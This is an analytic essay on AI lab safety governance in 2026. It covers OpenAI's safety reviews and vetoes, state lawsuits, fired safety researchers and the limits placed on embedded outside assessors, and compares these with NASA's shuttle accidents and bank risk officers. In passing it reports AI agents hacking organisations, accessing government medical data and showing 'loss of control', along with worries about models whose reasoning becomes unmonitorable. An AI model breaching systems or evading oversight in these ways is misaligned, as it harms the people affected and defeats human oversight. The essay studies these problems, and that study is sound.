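On 18 November, OpenAI described part of this as established practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It admitted that this slowed its releases, and cited the internal pause and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of what it was willing to hold back.

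The November post is also broader than the September guidelines. It describes three stages for a model, which are research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to outsiders, and says a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company now thinks frontier training during the research stage should have no live internet access.

A safety review is not necessarily a safety case, however, and the two documents describe the reviewers differently. Under the September document, a run could have continued only if each of the named senior leaders allowed it. In November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. That could mean that the SAG reviews only some decisions, or merely that it is entitled to review them. In both cases the SAG has a right to review, which is weaker than a right to refuse. The individual vetoes may well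 also exist, but the November wording is not evidence that they do.

By late 2026 the parts of the scheme had reached different stages. The on-call teams' duty to pause had been in effect since August. Safety cases existed in some form by November. The clearest evidence on the automatic pause, the dissenting report and the three vetoes is from September, when OpenAI was recommending them and had started to put them in place. Nobody has publicly reported any of the three leaders vetoing a run.

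Thezvi thought the September list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice if the company fully carried it out, but he doubted that even then it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. That verdict seems about right. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard blocked it. Otherwise, better containment could make a badly behaved model look well behaved.

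### Whether the company should decide alone

Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it alarming that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The company had repeatedly failed to secure its models and had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Google, Meta and others may not, because the rewards for having the best model are so large. He wants governments to be able to assess a model and decide whether it is safe enough to release.

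This objection is compatible with Toner's favourable view of the August pause. A company that makes a sincere sacrifice in September can still make a reckless decision the following March, perhaps under a different chief executive or with a rival two weeks ahead. OpenAI's actions in 2026 are some evidence of its priorities that year, but protecting people from later models requires a safeguard that still works when those priorities change. A veto held by an OpenAI employee only partly meets that requirement.

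OpenAI has moved some way towards Jackson's position. InfoCom reports that around the start of December, Altman and Brockman proposed common standards under which every lab would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of ability. They argued that this would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones, but they left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. They favoured a measure of ability based on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that this measure is hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

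In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company. Thezvi reports doubts about the claim's legal merit.

California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports these claims but quotes no reply to the lawsuit itself. It also reports that OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside assessors, which the company linked to a commitment it had made at the White House. OpenAI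 had responded to a similar charge about its priorities in the earlier New York Times article by saying that it was committed to safety, had slowed some of its development and recognised that its security had to improve faster.

These are allegations, and the number 80 is hard to interpret. The New York Times counted about a dozen cases in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach an organisation, so California is presumably counting milder incidents too. A company that starts monitoring more of its models will also find more misbehaviour, and that shouldn't make it look worse than a lab that doesn't monitor.

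Executives told the two worried employees that release dates came first, which fits the claim about culture. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a few months later fits it less well. Both could be consistent with the claim if the July attack changed how OpenAI's leaders weighed delays against risks, though it is unclear how long such a change would last.

The lawsuit could produce better evidence about safety staff's authority than any of the company's announcements. The public knows about the two employees' emails only because reporters saw them. If the case goes ahead, California can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over records of who objected to which test or release, when, and who decided to continue.

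## Dismissed safety researchers and the limits on outside assessors

Court records can show only the objections that someone was willing to make. OpenAI's staff may have become less willing to object in October 2026, because the company had just fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

### The dismissals

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He described his dismissal in an 8 October post on X, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting the week before, where he learned that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

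The only reason Korbak was given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, and nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so safety staff can search it for signs of misbehaviour, but this works only if the reasoning stays readable and honest.

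Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve this kind of monitoring. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Less is known about the case against Wang. The researchers' letter mentions that she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

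The dismissed researchers addressed this letter to OpenAI's directors, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a Mission Advisory Council. They said they had followed the working norms of the time and had talked to outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They denied being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI architectures that would be harder to monitor. They feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.

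OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, which Financial Express quotes at length, the company also mentioned "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to preserving the ability to monitor models.

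### What remains unproven

OpenAI did not say what the sensitive information was, who had received it or what the further breach was. It said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal reason. The researchers know what they did but can only infer why the company acted. No court, regulator or independent investigator is publicly known to have decided who is right.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule and still lose their job for another reason. People who explain a company's systems to outsiders have many more chances to break a rule about sensitive information. If every outside conversation carries a 1 percent risk of saying slightly too much, the chance of at least one breach is 5 percent after five conversations and 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100. A company that investigates the employee who talks to outsiders most will probably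 find a breach, whatever its reason for investigating.

It would help to know what prompted the investigation, and whether OpenAI has also dismissed people who committed similar breaches but had raised no concerns. But a lab has to be able to fire staff who give away secrets, including safety staff. If the breach was as serious as OpenAI says, the dismissals are weak evidence about how it treats dissent.

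Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that OpenAI fired two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024. The same article cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's firing gave employees no way to share information confidentially. Including the three dismissals in 2026, OpenAI has reportedly fired at least five safety researchers over the handling of information. That could be a pattern of retaliation, or safety researchers may talk to outsiders more than other staff do.

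If the letter is accurate, the three also had regular contact with directors and top executives, which many safety staff lack. That contact did not protect them, so an outsider who learns that a safety team can reach the board should still ask what happens to people who use that access.

### Why a veto needs people who speak up

OpenAI's September guidelines would let the head of safety veto a training run. But that person can use the veto only if someone reports a problem, and Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. This doesn't show who made the decision, but it may make a junior researcher hesitate before bringing the head of safety bad news.

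A small calculation shows how much such hesitation can matter. Let *q* be the chance that speaking up gets a problem fixed, *B* the value the employee places on fixing it, *p* the chance of losing the job for it, and *L* the cost of losing the job. The employee speaks up if

*q* × *B* > *p* × *L*

Suppose *B* is 10 and *L* is 100. If the employee's boss can only advise, *q* might be 0.2, and the employee will speak as long as *p* is below 2 percent. If the boss gets a veto and *q* rises to 0.6, the employee will speak as long as *p* is below 6 percent. A veto encourages employees to speak because their boss can act on what they say. But an employee who puts the risk of dismissal at 10 percent will keep quiet in both cases, so the veto will go unused.

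The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because people's willingness to speak depends on the risk they believe they face. The company hasn't explained what the three did wrong, so their colleagues can't tell which conversations could get them dismissed. A general description of the breach would have shown careful employees that they had little to fear, though it would have taken away some of the three's privacy.

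Nobody could detect this kind of fear from a safety budget. If OpenAI filled the three posts at the same salaries, its safety spending and organisation chart would stay the same, even if the new researchers never mentioned a problem.

### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In a resignation essay that thezvi quotes, he wrote "We need to talk about culture" and argued that people looking for the right rule or law were missing something deeper.

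Robinson thinks frontier labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He wants labs to use such expertise and, before building much more capable models, to develop new science for making sure that models behave well when nobody is watching.

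This argument is striking because it comes from the man who led the drafting of OpenAI's main rulebook. It also fits the case of the two employees who emailed top executives about poor monitoring. They could already reach those executives, so a rule giving staff that right would have changed nothing.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He said safety practices that had been good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every lab had to improve. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted having helped to popularise the idea of releasing models gradually and learning from their use. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied by defending the company's use of this approach. He argued that if it has now become too dangerous to make models much more powerful, the industry will have learned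 this from gradual release. Brundage still favours learning from experience, but objects to releasing models with flaws the company already knows about.

Thezvi thinks Robinson is right about OpenAI but asks for too little, because aviation practices would not be enough for a superintelligent system. A more practical problem is that a company can agree that its culture needs work without committing to anything. Outsiders can't inspect a culture directly, but they could count how many people OpenAI hires from aviation or nuclear safety and see whether any of them has a say over launch dates.

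### The promise of employee-like access

Outside assessors could, in principle, learn things that staff are afraid to say publicly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors, who work inside a lab for an extended period. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release, which could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier. Some of the worst dangers may appear while only the company's staff are using a model. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers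 everything, as well as on the model.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company can hire an independent auditor without giving the auditor an employee's access.

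The labs also wanted some control over what assessors could publish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessments included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is standard practice for security holes, because early publication helps attackers. In October, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over publication because they worried about exposing their trade secrets.

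### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with the arrangement METR already had at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Reported duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
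| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but none on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Not given | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |
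| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Not given | No approval needed; narrow redactions |

OpenAI's programme is much larger than its last outside investigation. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, which would be about 500 working days if they all worked full time, compared with the earlier team's 18 on site.

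However, outside assessors may look only at narrow areas. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes separate studies of a developer's internal incidents, of whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and of how much AI is speeding up its research. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The two were still discussing the scope of a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

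Thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's planned work for 2027 comes closest, because OpenAI intends to tell Transluce how it uses test results in release decisions. This information could show whether bad results ever change a launch, which outsiders have wanted to know since GPT-4o.

The assessors also differ in independence. OpenAI pays Apollo Research and Goodfire, while METR and Transluce work unpaid but may accept computing credits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. He also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, so it has evidently been willing to refuse the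 company.

In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concludes from terms like these that the assessments are not truly independent. That conclusion seems too harsh, at least for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask it to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can also tell readers how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

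### Talking to employees

The tightest limits concern conversations with staff. Apollo Research may speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, the station's source, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

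If an engineer tells Apollo Research that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often. But asking for confirmation also reveals that somebody has talked, and if OpenAI has approved only a few people who know about the test to speak with the assessors, it may be able to guess who did.

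That would worry employees anywhere, and especially at OpenAI. Six weeks earlier, the company had dismissed a researcher after complaining, by his account, about how he communicated with an assessor. Researchers on the approved list can't be sure how much they are allowed to tell an assessor, and those who aren't on it must tell OpenAI about a concern before discussing it with an assessor in any depth.

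OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The pilot still falls well short of "employee-like access", even if all of this is true and a pilot has to start with limited access. An ordinary employee can read Slack and ask a colleague a question without the company's approval. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni wrote that before he left, he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised much more.

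Thezvi noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord. OpenAI made a broad public promise and then measured itself against a narrower one, as it did with the 20 percent of compute.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions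 publicly without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic differs most from OpenAI in how assessors deal with staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. If that works as described, an employee can mention a worry over lunch without first getting onto a list. METR had also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Neither NDTV nor UA.News reports whether Anthropic agreed, so an employee may not know whether a manager could find out about a conversation with METR.

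Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and the lowest includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of the August risk report. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it has less freedom to publish than Apollo Research has at OpenAI. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage with more limited rights. Anthropic, like OpenAI, chooses its assessors, and it could presumably choose more agreeable ones after a damaging report.

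Anthropic's arrangement is still much closer to what both companies promised in September. It is probably also better evidence of commitment, because employees who can talk freely to METR may embarrass Anthropic in ways it cannot predict.

### Assessors can report but not stop

None of the reported terms at either company allows an assessor to delay or stop a release. Assessors can test, ask questions, warn and publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

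Public reports may also arrive too late. At the pace OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1 Astra, it could release two to four models during Apollo Research's four months, not counting any time for redactions and repairs. A damaging report could still affect the next launch, and the possibility of one may make the company more careful in the meantime.

OpenAI's agreements contain one promising way around this. According to Infobae, the SSC will receive the assessors' full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. An assessor who found something alarming could therefore take it to the committee, which can halt a release, without an executive summarising it first. An employee might be able to reach the committee through an assessor, but the company would hear about the conversation first unless it had already approved that employee to talk.

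## Evidence from spaceflight and banking

Evidence from AI labs cannot yet show whether safety staff's power to stop work prevents disasters, because there are too few comparable cases and no agreed measure of the risk avoided. Spaceflight and banking provide more evidence. After two space shuttle accidents, investigators worked out who had objected, to whom, and what happened next. In banking, economists could compare dozens of companies before and during a financial crisis.

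### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that supplied the boosters to NASA, had tried to stop the launch the night before. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed that evening from testimony.

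The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at 53°F, more soot had got past the first seal than on any other flight. At a teleconference that began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

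NASA's managers challenged Boisjoly's reasoning. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's certificates of readiness, said he could not recommend a launch either. He then asked for five minutes to talk to his colleagues privately.

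They talked for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

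Thiokol had something close to a veto that night, since Hardy had promised to respect its objection, but its managers held that veto and its engineers could only advise them. Zvi's belief that several vetoes would have prevented the accident is therefore plausible only if the engineers had held one. The launch poll that Rosenbacke and colleagues use as a model has a similar weakness. NASA polled its staff and contractors early that afternoon, before Boisjoly learned about the cold, and heard no concerns about the boosters.

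The burden of proof had also moved to those who opposed the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues had to try to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. A right to object is much weaker when the objector has to prove that something will fail. OpenAI's rule that staff must clear a serious security alert within 30 minutes or pause the work puts the burden back on those who want to continue.

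The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. But Mason said that NASA's comments had made little difference to him, and Hardy said that anyone who wanted to speak could have done so. NASA officials said they had resisted the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The engineers admitted that their data was thin, which supported NASA's objection, but having so little data about a temperature at which no shuttle had ever flown was also a reason to wait.

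The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, decided not to take it to the next level. The launch director, the shuttle programme manager and the head of NASA's spaceflight office all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had. These people had all the formal authority they needed, but the information had to pass through managers who considered the matter closed. (OpenAI's SSC depends on executives in a similar way for the SAG's recommendations.)

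NASA had its own safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in its chapter on the "silent safety program", describes an office that lacked both people and independence. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the safety staff shrank as launches became more frequent, and their director reported to the head of the department that developed the hardware.

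More staff might have given the engineers the evidence they lacked. NASA found damage or leakage at the boosters' main joints on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Marshall's head of quality said that this pattern "just jumps off the page" once somebody assembles the data, but nobody had done so. This supports the argument that a safety budget pays for the evidence needed to justify a veto, although a chart might not have changed the outcome if the people who made it weren't invited to the meeting.

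### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and enough staff to do its work. NASA created a safety office that July. In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the new office never received what the commission had intended. Its head had no direct authority, and safety staff around the agency still depended for funding on the programmes they checked, each of which "bought" safety services from one of NASA's centres. Government auditors recommended central funding in 1990, and most of NASA's safety managers seemed to agree, but NASA had not introduced it by Columbia's final flight.

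Responsibilities also overlapped. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. He also led a supposedly independent review before each launch, which meant assessing his own work.

The Board rejected NASA's claim that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". Shuttle managers treated the foam strike as a maintenance matter before anyone had analysed it, and did not authorise photographs of the wing in orbit. Safety staff mostly stayed silent. When they wanted to object, they had to persuade a committee in which the other side nearly always had more information and more analysts.

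The shuttle programme had also been short of money. The political scientist John Logsdon told PBS that its budget and workforce had each fallen by 40 percent during the 1990s. These figures cover the whole programme, so they don't show how large the cuts to safety staff were.

The Board wanted to take certain decisions away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. Warwick quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board's main organisational recommendation was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. According to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now, this body would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also analyse risks and trends, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund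 it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The right to decide what counts as an anomaly might have mattered in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The shuttle programme manager testified that before Challenger, the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never triggered the reports that would have gone to him. Before Columbia, managers had come to regard foam strikes as a routine repair issue. Someone at an AI lab makes the same choice when deciding whether a model's odd behaviour was an incident or a bug.

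The Board asked for decision rights and independent funding together, perhaps because adding to one achieves little when the other is very low. Suppose a safety team prevents an accident only if it spots the danger and its objection then holds. A well-funded team without power might have an 80 percent chance of spotting the danger and a 10 percent chance of its objection holding, so it would prevent 8 percent of accidents (0.8 × 0.1). A powerful team without analysts might have the reverse odds and would also prevent 8 percent. A team with a 50 percent chance of each would prevent 25 percent.

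In 1990 the auditors complained mainly about where the money came from. Even a large safety team may avoid upsetting the managers who will set its budget next year. Control over funding is a kind of authority, and an annual total doesn't show who has it. OpenAI's leadership decides on releases and also provides resources for the safety framework, which is close to the arrangement the Board wanted NASA to end.

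A year before the accident, a task force supported by the research organisation RAND had proposed a simpler version of this idea. Certifying a launch would take three keys. An independent safety body would hold one, and NASA and the main contractor would hold the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations. It required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, but not to have the authority running by then.

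### Did independent authority work elsewhere?

The Board based its recommendation partly on three organisations with much better safety records, including the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear reactor programmes. Both programmes keep technical and funding authority over safety separate from the managers who run projects. The Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its reactor programme protects its director with a term of at least eight years, while members of OpenAI's SAG serve one-year terms.

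The third was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and writes a formal letter once it has verified that a rocket is ready. The Board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with this verification failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector.

Not all of this success can be credited to independence. The Board chose organisations it already knew to be successful and didn't look for independent authorities that had failed. The Air Force may also have used more proven rockets than commercial customers did, or spent more on preparing them. These bodies also had plenty of resources. The Aerospace Corporation employed about 2,200 technical staff and had its own laboratories, and the submarine programme was relatively immune to budget pressure. Their records support the combination of independence and resources that the Board asked for, but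 can't show how much each contributed.

### Risk officers in banks

Banking allows a more systematic test, because many similar banks went through the same crisis with different internal arrangements. Most large banks have a chief risk officer, who monitors the risks that traders and lenders take. Like a lab's head of safety, this officer may have to oppose profitable business.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied a little over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks) in the United States between 1995 and 2010. They built a risk management index for each company and year from six items:

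| Item | What it records |
|---|---|
| Presence | Whether the company has a chief risk officer for the whole business |
| Rank | Whether that person is an executive officer |
| Top five | Whether that person is among the five best-paid executives |
| Centrality | The risk officer's total pay divided by the chief executive's |
| Experience | Whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance |
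| Activity | Whether that committee meets more often than the average bank's |

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combined the items into one number, with weights chosen so that the number captures as much as possible of what the items have in common. Centrality is the risk officer's pay divided by the chief executive's, so a bank where the risk officer earns $2 million and the chief executive $8 million has a centrality of 0.25. The measure assumes that companies tend to pay people according to how much they matter.

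The main measure of danger was tail risk, a bank's average percentage loss in share value on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. That is 12 or 13 days out of about 250.

Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. The second result is useful because that period also includes long booms, whereas any cautious bank should do relatively well in a crash.

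A cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer deserves little of the credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences in culture but not of changes in it. If a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets, the index rises and the risk falls, even if the officer had no part in the sale. Bias could also hide some of the officer's benefit, because a bank planning a risky expansion has a reason to hire a stronger risk officer.

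Pay is also a rough measure of power. If the chief executive takes a pay cut, centrality rises even though nobody has gained authority. A risk officer may be well paid because other banks want to hire them, or may receive much of their pay in shares, which could make them less willing to oppose profitable trades.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines, which are closer to decision rights, in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They compared American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board with banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The first group had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis. Conventional measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

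This study is somewhat better evidence for authority than the index, because a bank can change whom its risk officer reports to without spending more on risk management. The selection problem remains, however. The study also measured how banks did in a bad period, so it can't show whether the same reporting line would have reduced their profits in a good one.

By contrast, a later study by the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that the officers might have been expected to restrain. The sociologists suggested that many risk officers saw their job as increasing returns for a given level of risk, so they advocated for the new products. They also suggested that other managers policed themselves less once someone else was in charge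 of risk.

The studies examined different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank created a risk officer post and what it then bought, while the other two looked at the officer's standing and how the bank fared. A weak risk officer could be worse than none if traders become less careful and nobody restrains them. The same could happen at an AI lab whose engineers assume the safety team will catch anything serious.

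None of the three studies compares a risk officer's authority with the size of the risk budget. The index leaves out the risk department's staff and computers, and a bank that makes its risk officer a top executive probably gives that officer a larger department too. Some of the apparent benefit of authority could therefore come from spending. Separating the two effects would require data on authority and budget for the same banks, including some with a powerful risk officer and a small department and others with the reverse.

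### Friction and capture

Banks usually divide such work according to the Three Lines Model, which Schuett describes. The first line is the teams that serve customers, and they are ultimately responsible for the risks they take. The second line, which normally includes the chief risk officer, supports and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, examines the whole system and reports to the board. In a lab, the safety staff who test models and advise on releases are roughly a second line, and the team Schuett proposes would be a third.

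Schuett cites research linking internal audit to better financial performance and fraud prevention, but concedes that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it is only as effective as its staff are at recognising bad practice.

Safety requirements slow work down, and organisations under pressure tend to remove them. In 1983 NASA dropped the requirement for its centres to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme manager. The safety director at Johnson Space Center, who submitted the change, later said the old rules had not been productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. Three years later the programme manager did not know about the O-ring problems.

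People can also overestimate how long a safety objection will delay work. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol's new temperature limit might prevent a launch until April. That afternoon, Thiokol had first suggested waiting until noon or later the next day. An organisation could judge such complaints more easily if it recorded how long each objection delayed its work.

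A control function is captured when it comes to serve the people it is supposed to check, which can happen without bribery or bad faith. At the Kennedy Space Center, quality inspectors worked inside the department that prepared shuttles for flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried that they would become too "familiar" with the work to judge it. Someone who eats lunch with the engineers every day, knows how hard they have worked and depends on their manager for funding may find reasons to accept a borderline result.

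A veto doesn't protect its holder from any of this. A captured safety chief can approve everything despite having strong formal power to refuse. This is the selection objection again, except that the person changes after being appointed. Direct funding, a long term of office and access to the board all make capture harder.

Schuett's reply also applies to budgets. A captured safety team with more money will produce more reports that support what management wanted to do anyway.

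### What carries over to AI labs

The organisational lessons carry over best because they depend little on the technology. A lab can require the product team to show that a model is safe, rather than requiring safety staff to show that it is dangerous. It can also send objections to the board without an executive's summary, fund safety staff separately from the products they assess, and ask engineers whether they agree before a manager speaks for them. Each of these measures would have addressed a specific failure at NASA or Thiokol.

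Thiokol's engineers could at least name a minimum temperature for launch, and a bank can count its bad loans. AI labs have no comparable figure for the chance that a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon, so a technical authority would often have to enforce standards that its own staff were still developing. This makes strict rules harder to write, so more depends on the judgement of whoever applies them.

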